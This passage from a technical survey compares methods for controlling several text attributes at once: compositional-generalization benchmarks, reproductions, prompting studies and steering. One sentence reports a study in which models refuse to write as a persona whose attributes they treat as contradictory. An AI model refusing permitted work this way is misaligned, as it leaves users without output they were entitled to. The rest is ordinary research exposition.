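The drops for PriorControl and the search are hard to interpret. Their results on the original sample exactly match those in the papers that introduced them, while their results on the skewed data come from new training runs. Something besides scarcity must also have changed, because the search's success on "business" in negative texts fell from 96.7% to 67.7% even though the skew had made that combination more common.

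MacLaSa and LatentOps, which Liu and colleagues retrained, give better evidence. With the skewed data, in which negative sentiment was common and positive sentiment rare, MacLaSa's success on sentiment rose from 91.5% to 95.0% for negative requests and fell from 78.5% to 69.8% for positive ones. LatentOps's success rose from 86.1% to 96.3% for negative requests and fell from 66.4% to 59.9% for positive ones. One would expect these changes if scarcity itself causes part of the problem.

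MAGIC is clearly the least affected by the skew, but its perplexity on the original sample was worse than PriorControl's (55.3 compared with 29.6). Its sentiment scores may also be inflated. The classifier that labels its training stories has the same architecture as the one that grades its output, and both were trained on Yelp reviews, so MAGIC may learn patterns specific to the grading classifier.

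It also didn't solve the hardest case, positive business text, where its success on topic was 68.0% with the original sample and 64.8% with the skewed one. Tests of the sentiment parts help explain why. When Liu and colleagues combined the sentiment part from a positive story with the topic part from a negative one, only 60.6% of the texts came out positive, and without the third loss that share fell to 20.7%. The opposite combination gave 98.8% negative texts. Even when both parts came from the same positive story, only 67.5% of the texts were positive.

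The third loss needs the average of real stories that have the target combination, so MAGIC can make a rare combination more common, but it has no average to use as a target when the combination is missing altogether.

### Withholding combinations on purpose

*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CompMCTG, a benchmark that tests systems on attribute combinations missing from their training data. Compositional generalization is the ability to produce a new combination after learning its attributes in other combinations. For example, a system might train on positive reviews by men and negative reviews by women, then have to write a negative review in a man's style.

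The benchmark uses four sets of reviews in which every text has a label for every aspect:

| Dataset | Aspects | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Fyelp | Sentiment, gender, cuisine, tense | 40 |
| Amazon | Sentiment, product type | 12 |
| YELP | Sentiment, singular or plural person, tense | 8 |
| Mixture | Sentiment, subject (films, hotels, tablets, cars) | 8 |

Zhong and colleagues withhold combinations in three ways. *Hold-Out* removes a single combination and repeats the test for each one. *Few-Shot* keeps as few combinations as possible while still showing every attribute at least once, which leaves five of the 40 in Fyelp. *ACD* withholds half of the combinations, chosen so that pairs of attributes differ as much as possible between training and testing.

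ACD stands for attribute compound divergence. For each pair of attributes, such as "negative" with "plural", let $p$ be its share of all pairs in the training combinations and $q$ its share in the withheld ones. The divergence is

$$D=1-\sum p^{\alpha}q^{1-\alpha},$$

where the sum runs over all pairs and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If every pair is equally common in both halves, $D$ is 0. If no pair occurs in both, $D$ is 1.

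YELP, with three aspects of two attributes each, shows why the choice of half matters. One possible training half is

- positive, singular, present
- positive, plural, past
- negative, singular, past
- negative, plural, present.

Each of the 12 possible pairs occurs once in the training half and once in the withheld half, so $D=0$. A system tested on "negative, plural, past" was trained on "negative" with "plural", "negative" with "past", and "plural" with "past". If the training half instead contains "positive, singular, present" and the three combinations that differ from it in one attribute, three pairs occur only in training, three occur only in the withheld half, and six occur in both. Each shared pair makes up one twelfth of each half's total, so the sum is 6/12 and $D=0.5$, the highest value possible for this dataset if every attribute has to appear in training. With this split, none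 of the pairs in "negative, plural, past" appear in training.

Random halves can therefore make a system look better than it is. On Fyelp, CTRL and DCG (a method described below) performed almost as well on unseen combinations as on seen ones with random halves, but the drop was measurably larger for both with ACD.

### How far each method falls

The table shows average success on combinations that were in the training data and on those that weren't.

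| Method | Hold-Out, seen | Hold-Out, unseen | ACD, seen | ACD, unseen | Few-Shot, seen | Few-Shot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection search | 84.8% | 55.6% | 85.5% | 49.5% | 87.8% | 51.5% |
| PriorControl | 73.6% | 49.9% | 78.2% | 50.1% | 85.2% | 51.7% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.8% | 80.4% | 81.2% | 69.8% | 79.9% | 57.6% |
| CTRL | 78.9% | 75.1% | 77.8% | 70.0% | 77.9% | 65.9% |
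| DCG | 79.7% | 76.7% | 78.4% | 67.7% | 78.9% | 59.3% |
| FUDGE | 59.4% | 42.1% | 57.2% | 41.5% | 58.0% | 40.9% |
| PPLM | 41.1% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 39.6% | 43.1% | 40.2% |

A system that ignored the requested attributes would average about 41% across the four datasets. PPLM was already close to that baseline on combinations seen in training, so its small losses on unseen combinations mean little. On unseen combinations, FUDGE was also at about the baseline, and the search with ACD was only about nine points above it.

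These figures are averages over aspects, so they can hide complete failures. If a system trained only on negative film reviews writes a negative review every time it is asked for a positive one, it gets the topic right and the sentiment wrong, so its average success is 50% and its joint success is zero.

Amazon and Mixture have only two aspects, so their ACD split is the same as their Few-Shot split. These two datasets account for nearly all of the contrastive prefixes' drop in average success in the ACD columns, from 81.2% to 69.8%. The averages imply that success fell from about 85% to 63% on Amazon and Mixture, while on Fyelp and YELP it fell only from an average of 77.6% to 76.4%. Withholding half of the combinations barely reduced the prefixes' success as long as each attribute still appeared in several other combinations.

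### Why a search can't find an intersection that isn't there

Zhong and colleagues classify the search and PriorControl as separately trained, although their attributes share an encoder. Both methods' scores fell by more than 20 points even when the training data lacked only one combination. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues plotted the search's latent space after training on Mixture with just four combinations: negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets, and positive reviews of cars.

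The sentences formed four groups, one for each attribute combination in the training data. The regions for "positive" and "film" had almost no overlap, so a search for a positive film review can only average positive car reviews with negative film reviews. No training sentence lies near that average.

In the earlier three-aspect test, no text was labeled as both positive and business, though some of the business stories were cheerful. CompMCTG leaves out the text of the withheld combinations as well as the labels.

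Another problem with the four-combination split is that "positive" and "car" apply to exactly the same training texts, so no method can learn from the labels which words express approval and which describe a car. A system can separate the two only by using what its language model learned before. With Hold-Out, it also trains on positive reviews of hotels and tablets. The contrastive prefixes lost 3.4 points in that test, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the search's loss of 29.3. Learned prefixes can apply "positive" to a new subject, whereas the search has to start from existing sentences.

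Zhong and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-7B and a 2023 version of ChatGPT, giving each model five examples in the prompt. With ACD, success fell from 63.0% on seen combinations to 42.1% on unseen ones for LLaMA-2, and from 57.1% to 49.8% for ChatGPT. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The prompts also made the task unusually hard by replacing attribute names with codes such as "cuisine-0", which the models had to interpret from the examples. All five examples had the requested combination when it was a seen one, but for unseen combinations the examples were random and might not include a requested code at all. The drop therefore doesn't show that either model had trouble combining attributes it understood.

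### Making all attributes share one network

*Seen to Unseen* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DCG for dialogue. DCG takes the language model's own embeddings of the words that name the attributes, such as "happiness" and "question", and passes them through one small network to produce the prompt, whereas most prompt-based methods train separate vectors for each attribute. The language model stays fixed. Because the same network processes every attribute, what it learns from one combination can carry over to another.

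A contrastive loss discourages the system from ignoring part of the request. For a reply $r$ to a dialogue $d$ with the combination $c$, it is

$$\mathcal L_D=-\log\frac{p(r\mid d,c)}{p(r\mid d,c)+\sum_{c'}p(r\mid d,c')},$$

where each $c'$ is an invented combination that differs from $c$ in at least one attribute. Contrastive prefixes compare attributes within one aspect, whereas this loss compares whole combinations. A happy question has to be more probable under "happiness, question" than under "happiness, inform", which isn't possible if the prompt conveys only the emotion.

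Zeng and colleagues trained DCG on 18 combinations of an emotion and a dialogue act, such as asking or informing, and tested it on six others. Its success rates on the new combinations were 70.7% for emotion and 39.0% for act, only 0.4 and 0.1 points below its rates on seen combinations. CTRL's rates fell more, by 3.9 points to 67.3% for emotion and by 9.7 points to 33.5% for act. Removing the contrastive loss lowered DCG's success rate to 60.4% for emotion but hardly changed it for act.

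The shared network can also handle attributes that are whole sentences. In a second test, each combination was four or five statements about a speaker, such as "I've four sisters", and the training data had 11,566 different combinations. Training a separate prompt for every statement would be impractical.

CompMCTG shows the limits of this approach. In Fyelp's Few-Shot test, which left only five attribute combinations in the training data, DCG fell from 68.3% to 50.6%, while CTRL fell from 69.5% to 59.8%. A shared network still needs training examples that pair an attribute with a variety of others to learn which part of the text expresses it.

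### Practicing on recombined attributes

Zhong and colleagues propose Meta-MCTG, a procedure that trains a system to recombine attributes. It applies to systems that train on fully labeled text, and each update has two steps.

First, the program draws a batch $B$ and computes where an ordinary training step would take the parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta_1=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta;B).$$

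It doesn't adopt $\theta_1$ yet. It draws a second batch $B'$ from the training data, whose combinations don't occur in $B$ but use only attributes that do. If $B$ contains "positive, sports, past" and "negative, film, present", then $B'$ might contain "positive, film, past". The real update uses both losses:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\bigl[\mathcal L(\theta;B)+\lambda\,\mathcal L(\theta_1;B')\bigr].$$

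The second loss is low when learning from $B$ also helps with $B'$, so the update favors parameters at which the gradients of the two batches' losses don't conflict. But $\lambda$ was only 0.01 in most experiments, so this effect was weak.

The gains were correspondingly small. Zhong and colleagues applied the procedure to CTRL, DCG and contrastive prefixes in 18 tests on unseen combinations. Success rose in 17 of them, by at most 3.64 points and about 0.9 on average. They also used the results to adjust $\lambda$, which may have increased the gains slightly. The largest gain was CTRL's on YELP with ACD, from 74.6% to 78.3%, well short of its 86.1% on seen combinations. The procedure can't be used with Few-Shot training sets, where it is needed most, because they contain no recombinations for it to use.

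### Unusual combinations in newer models

Current language models are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely tell whether a combination was missing, so they test unusual combinations instead. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) asked models to write as people with several traits. On average, the models were 9.7% less steerable toward personas whose traits rarely occur together, and the difference was largest for political views. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a more complete failure, in which a model refuses to write as a persona because it treats the attributes as contradictory.

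Radevski and colleagues' trained "and" vector allows a more controlled test because they kept four behaviors out of its training: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. On Qwen3-8B, joint success was 14 points lower on pairs that included a new behavior than on pairs of familiar ones. The new behaviors must be harder in themselves, because the gap was even larger, at 19 points, with written instructions, which involved no training on either group. German and title case, for example, conflict because German has its own rules for capital letters. Relative to instructions, the vector did better on the new combinations than on the familiar ones.

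That test covers only requirements a program can check exactly. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) found that attributes that vary by degree are harder to control separately. They asked models to rewrite texts, changing up to three of four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. People often want a text to be more formal and longer, but seldom more formal and shorter, so the researchers sampled evenly to give rare requests the same weight as common ones.

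Side effects can be measured by treating each request and each result as a movement in a space with one dimension per property. Suppose a user wants formality to rise by 0.4 and length to stay the same, but the rewrite raises formality by 0.3 and length by 0.4. The text has moved a total distance of 0.5, and its movement at right angles to the request is 0.4, so the side effect is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A perfect rewrite would score 0.

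The best model on this measure, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median of 0.718. At that value, a text moves about as far at right angles to the requested direction as it moves in that direction. When a request involves several properties, some of the movement at right angles comes from changing them in the wrong proportions. Newer and larger models were not meaningfully better overall, and the GPT and Qwen3 models showed similar side effects. Chang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to link properties that can in principle vary independently.

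Telling the models not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request worked better, so the models can produce suitable texts, but this takes a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on two properties, reading difficulty and formality. The trained model did about as well as choosing the best of 128 attempts, though side effects remained.

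## How the methods compare on equal terms and against plain prompting

Most scores so far come from papers introducing a method, each with its own openings, classifiers and settings. Lorandi and Belz instead ran twelve systems under the same conditions. Two were general language models given only written requests, so their study also compares specialized methods with plain prompting.

### Twelve systems under the same conditions

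To avoid choosing systems by preference, Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, in September 2023. They found 380 papers, of which 201 dealt with controlled generation and 110 proposed a new model or method. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten came with public code and trained models. They dropped two systems whose topics didn't match the others', then added two widely used systems from outside the archive and two language models, Falcon 40B Instruct and LLaMA-2 70B Chat.

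Every system continued openings from four collections: the 35 short openings common in this field, 5,000 neutral openings from web text, 1,571 from stories, and 625 captions. The final scores weight each collection by its size, so the web openings account for 69% of a score and the 35 openings Gu and colleagues used account for half a percent.

Only five of the systems handled sentiment and topic together. Three classifiers graded each attribute by majority vote. The last column is the product of the separate success rates for sentiment and topic.

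| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Joint success | Product of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-2, request only | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-2, with two examples | 77.5% | 48.7% | 63.1% | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Falcon, request only | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% | 27.6% |
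| Falcon, with two examples | 63.7% | 37.9% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| Intersection search | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Lorandi and Belz write that PPLM has the best joint success, but PriorControl scores two points higher in their table. PPLM's score isn't really comparable with the others, because PPLM had an equivalent for only one of the four topics, science and technology, and its requests seem to have covered that topic alone. A system that always wrote about technology and picked a sentiment at random would score 50% on such requests, and PPLM scored 51.9%.

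PriorControl, which steers the small GPT-2 medium, therefore scores 5.5 points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model given a one-sentence request. Its average success of 75.2% is far above its joint success of 53.9%, but the systems rank in the same order on both measures.

### What the product of the two rates can show

For every system, the joint success rate is within two points of the product of the separate rates for sentiment and topic. We'd expect this if failures on the two attributes were unrelated.

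It doesn't follow that controlling one attribute leaves the other alone. If a topic request made every text a little less likely to have the right sentiment, the sentiment rate would fall and the product would still match. To detect that kind of interference, we have to compare each rate with the rate for the same attribute requested alone:

| System | Sentiment alone | Sentiment with topic | Topic alone | Topic with sentiment |
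|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | 92.4% | 85.5% | 82.7% | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-2, request only | 89.1% | 87.6% | 56.0% | 55.7% |

PriorControl's topic score fell by 17.8 points when it also had to control sentiment. LLaMA-2 lost almost nothing on either aspect when prompted for both, but its joint score was low because it did badly on topics even when the prompt specified nothing else.

The match can also hide a conflict within particular combinations, because the rates pool all eight. Suppose a system succeeds on each attribute 90% of the time for one combination and 50% for another, and failures on the two attributes are independent within each combination. Joint success is then 81% for the first and 25% for the second, or 53% overall. But the pooled rate for each attribute is 70%, which gives a product of only 49%. Pooling alone puts joint success four points above the product, so an exact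 match here would mean that, within combinations, texts that succeeded on one attribute were slightly less likely to succeed on the other.

### Why the intersection search scored at chance

The intersection search's rates match those of a system that ignores the request, to within 0.1 points.

The original procedure works, however. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, had already run the search with the original code, trained model, grading scripts and 35 openings. Its success rate averaged 88.4% across sentiment, topic and non-toxicity, compared with 87.4% in the original paper. It succeeded on sentiment in 84.9% of texts and on topic in 84.5%, so at least 69.4% had both the intended sentiment and the intended topic.

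A technical fault is a more likely explanation than the new openings. New openings could make the method less accurate, but they probably wouldn't reduce both aspects to chance at once, and PriorControl, which builds on the same kind of latent space, handled the same openings. If the requests never reached the model, or the labels were mismatched with the texts, each text would be graded against what amounts to a random request, giving 50%, 25% and 12.5% regardless of content. The 12.5% is therefore very weak evidence against the method, though the published figures don't show what went wrong.

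DExperts shows the same pattern. It raises the probabilities of tokens favored by a model trained on, for example, positive text and lowers those favored by a model trained on negative text. Its sentiment score on the web openings was originally 95.4%, but it was 50.5% in the comparative study, again about chance.

### Original and repeated scores

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores directly with those in the original papers, all for one attribute at a time:

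| System | Aspect | Original score | Repeated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | Sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| PriorControl | Topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.31, which isn't statistically significant with eight pairs, but it rises to 0.74 when DExperts is excluded. This suggests that published scores help predict how systems will rank when other people re-run them, though the scores can be off by 10 to 30 points and re-running a system sometimes fails outright.

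The 2024 reproduction supports this. With the original scripts, all 18 comparisons between the search and two versions of PriorControl came out in the same order as before. Fluency and diversity scores were less stable, because Gu and colleagues hadn't published the code for them. When Lorandi and Belz scored the search's original texts with their own programs, distinctness was 59.0% instead of 49.5%.

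### How the graders affect the result

Part of PriorControl's drop on topic may come from stricter grading. Gu and colleagues' topic grader consists of four yes-or-no classifiers, and their script seems to check only the one for the requested topic. If a text requested as "business" got 70% for "business" and 90% for "world", the original script would accept it. Lorandi and Belz chose the topic with the highest probability, so this grader would label the text "world".

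Using three classifiers reduces the influence of any one classifier's quirks, but they can still share a bias. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, the dataset from which PriorControl also learned its topics. This gives a system that imitates AG News stories an advantage over one that writes about business in some other way. LLaMA-2 was not told about the dataset. Its prompt asked for a text with, for example, "positive sentiment and World topic", without explaining that "World" is AG News's heading for international news. Someone who didn't know that could easily write about travel or nature. The 55.7% on topic may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the model's ability.

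The sentiment graders are more varied. Two were trained on short film-review sentences and one on Yelp reviews. The Yelp classifier, which produced many of Gu and colleagues' scores, had 98.0% precision but only 72.9% recall on Yelp itself. If those figures are for the "positive" class, it missed more than a quarter of the positive reviews, which would lower scores for positive requests in every paper that relied on it.

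The prompts with examples were also poor. In the sentiment test on web openings, the samples of "positive" and "negative" writing included a sentence about tectonic activity on the moon and another about a sail that a company planned to fly, both neutral in tone. Unsurprisingly, both language models did worse with examples than without.

Perplexity had a different problem. Falcon's texts had an average perplexity of 12,328 with a plain request, compared with 46.7 for PriorControl. An average like this can come from a few extreme texts: if 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has a perplexity of a million, the mean is about 10,000. Lorandi and Belz prefer the syntactic log-odds ratio,

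$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\bigl(\ln p_M(S)-\ln p_u(S)\bigr),$$

where $p_M(S)$ is the text's probability under a language model and $p_u(S)$ is the product of its tokens' overall frequencies. A rare word no longer counts against a text if it fits the context. For instance, a word with a frequency of one in a million and a probability of one in a thousand at that point contributes $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. Higher is better. LLaMA-2 with a plain request scored 13.1, PPLM 12.7, PriorControl 11.9 and Falcon 11.3, so Falcon's text was the least fluent of these but not absurdly so.

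### Prompting for two properties at several strengths

LLaMA-2 and Falcon date from 2023, and asking for "positive" or "negative" text is a coarse request. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models can follow a prompt that sets the strength of two properties, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The study used Llama 3.2-11B, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3-14B, and paired properties that people can easily tell apart: humor with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. The models wrote arguments, continued stories and turned structured data into prose, with 75 inputs for each task.

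For each input, a model wrote five texts, one per level of the property under test. GPT-4.1 then compared the texts in pairs and chose the one in each pair that showed more of the property. Labroo and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts, because model judges can favor a text for its position in the pair. When they had asked the judge to rank all five texts at once, it placed the first text last disproportionately often.

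The pairwise verdicts give a ranking, which they compared with the requested order by Spearman's correlation. For five texts without ties this is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{5\,(5^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a text's requested and judged rank. A perfect order gives 1, an exactly reversed order gives −1, and swapping two neighbors gives 0.9. The table averages the reported correlations over the three tasks. In the "with second" columns, the prompt also set a randomly chosen level for the other property in the pair.

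| Property | Llama, alone | Llama, with second | Gemma, alone | Gemma, with second | Qwen, alone | Qwen, with second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Clarity | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Politeness | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Formality | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
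| Assertiveness | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Every figure falls when a second property is added, even though there are no control modules to compete for attention or combine badly. Interference is evidently not limited to prefixes and steering directions. But the size of the drop varies greatly between models. Llama lost more than half of its control over humor, while Qwen lost 0.05, so the paper's title describes Llama much better than Qwen.

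The requested level of the second property could also matter. When Gemma described structured data, its control of assertiveness was 0.28 when the prompt asked for no formality and 0.86 when it asked for the most formality. I expect a casual tone leaves fewer ways to sound forceful about a table of facts, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Clarity is a poor test of interference, at least for Llama, which couldn't reliably vary clarity even when it was the only attribute requested. On arguments, its correlation in that setting was −0.02. These models may write clearly regardless of the prompt.

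Some of the drops may come from the judge, because judging is harder when texts differ in a second property, although Labroo and colleagues found its verdicts fairly well aligned with people's. The scoring also limits what the drops mean because the correlations, like average success, treat each property separately.

### Many instructions at once

Larger and more recent models have mostly been tested on instructions that a program can check. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on requests containing one to twelve instructions each. The instructions were of 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter, including certain words, or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The study used fixed rules to check every answer, since a model acting as judge might also struggle with many conditions at once.

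| Model | Success per instruction | All instructions met | Number at which joint success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

The two measures rank models differently when averaged over requests of every length. Gemini 3.1 Pro was third of 15 models on meeting all instructions but eleventh on success per instruction. It also left out the required answer tags about half the time, which makes its score harder to interpret.

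Vasileva found that failing one instruction was nearly unrelated to failing another, with an average correlation of 0.067 over 601 pairs. The few strong correlations had mechanical causes. For example, writing the wrong number of sentences breaks both a required sentence count and an acrostic.

Yet the instructions did weaken each other. Success per instruction, averaged over the models, followed

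$$72.0\%\times0.922^{\,k-1}$$

for $k$ instructions, so each extra one cost about 8% of the remaining rate. This is the situation that the product of rates can't detect: failures are almost independent, and every instruction still suffers from the presence of the others.

Multiplying the average success rates for individual instructions can greatly underestimate how often models follow all of them. With eight instructions, models followed each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time, but multiplying the averages gives only 0.08%. Averaging over strong and weak models can produce such a gap. For example, if one model in ten follows 95% of instructions and the rest follow 35%, the average is 41%, but nearly 7% of requests succeed in full, almost all of them from the strong model.

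Asking the models to plan first made no real difference. Letting them check and revise their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, moved the point where joint success drops below half by one or two instructions. *SWE-IF* (2025) found a similar decline with software instructions. Given three or more, most advanced models met all of them less than half the time. Models did better when the instructions came over several turns than all at once.

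Neither test provides much evidence about controlling sentiment or topic. Counting words is harder for a language model than sounding cheerful. Vasileva's models included required words in 98% of answers when that was the only instruction, and avoided a forbidden word equally often. Compliance with these word-choice instructions also declined most slowly as more instructions were added, while compliance with structural requirements declined twice as fast. A request for a positive, non-toxic text about business is probably much closer in difficulty to the word-choice instructions than to the structural ones.

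### What control modules still offer

Prompting needs no training data, and a user can request a new attribute by naming it. Control modules are now useful mainly for finer control of an attribute's strength and for smaller models.

Labroo and colleagues' results show that a prompt can put five levels of one property in the right order, but rank correlation ignores the spacing between levels. If a model's five texts had humor scores of 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, the correlation would still be a perfect 1, although a user asking for the middle level would get almost no humor.

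*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets users turn a phrase in their prompt, such as "funny", into a slider. The program adjusts the next-token probabilities according to the slider's position. Zhang and colleagues report that this gives stronger and better calibrated control than writing a number on a scale into the prompt. In a study with 12 people, the sliders also helped participants get closer to a target style. The method needs no training, so fine control of an attribute's strength isn't unique to trained modules. It requires access to the model's token probabilities.

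Steering directions have an adjustable strength too, but the same number can mean a small change for one direction and a large one for another. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, make the scale comparable by setting an activation's position along the direction instead of pushing it a fixed distance. If $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average activations with and without the trait, and $u$ is the direction between them with length 1, then

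$$t(\alpha)=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\bar a+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\bar b,\qquad x\leftarrow x+\bigl(u\cdot(t(\alpha)-x)\bigr)u .$$

Suppose $\bar a$ lies at 3 along the direction and $\bar b$ at −1. A strength of 0.5 corresponds to position 2. An activation at 0 moves up by 2 and one at 2.5 moves down by 0.5, so both end at the requested strength.

A better scale doesn't remove interference between attributes. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic (less prone to telling users what they want to hear) and warmer. Without steering, the model scored 85.0% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Adding both directions in the usual way gave 51.5% and 30.0%, while setting positions in coordinates that separate the two traits gave 51.5% and 43.0%. Both methods made the model less sycophantic, but also less warm.

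Small models gain more from modules because they follow prompts less reliably. When Labroo and colleagues asked for only humor in arguments, the correlation for Llama-3B was 0.46, but it fell to 0.16 when they also asked for persuasiveness. For a Phi model with 3.8 billion parameters, it fell from 0.38 to 0.08. Jointly trained gates also beat written instructions in tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, whose largest model had 14 billion parameters.

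Compared with prompting a large model, PriorControl mainly saves memory. In the comparative study, it used 6.6 GB and LLaMA-2 70B used 137.9 GB. PriorControl was slower, at 3.5 seconds per text against 1.9, though LLaMA-2 ran on a more powerful graphics processor. Someone who already runs a large model for other purposes needs no extra memory to prompt it, and adding a sentence to the prompt takes less work than training a module.
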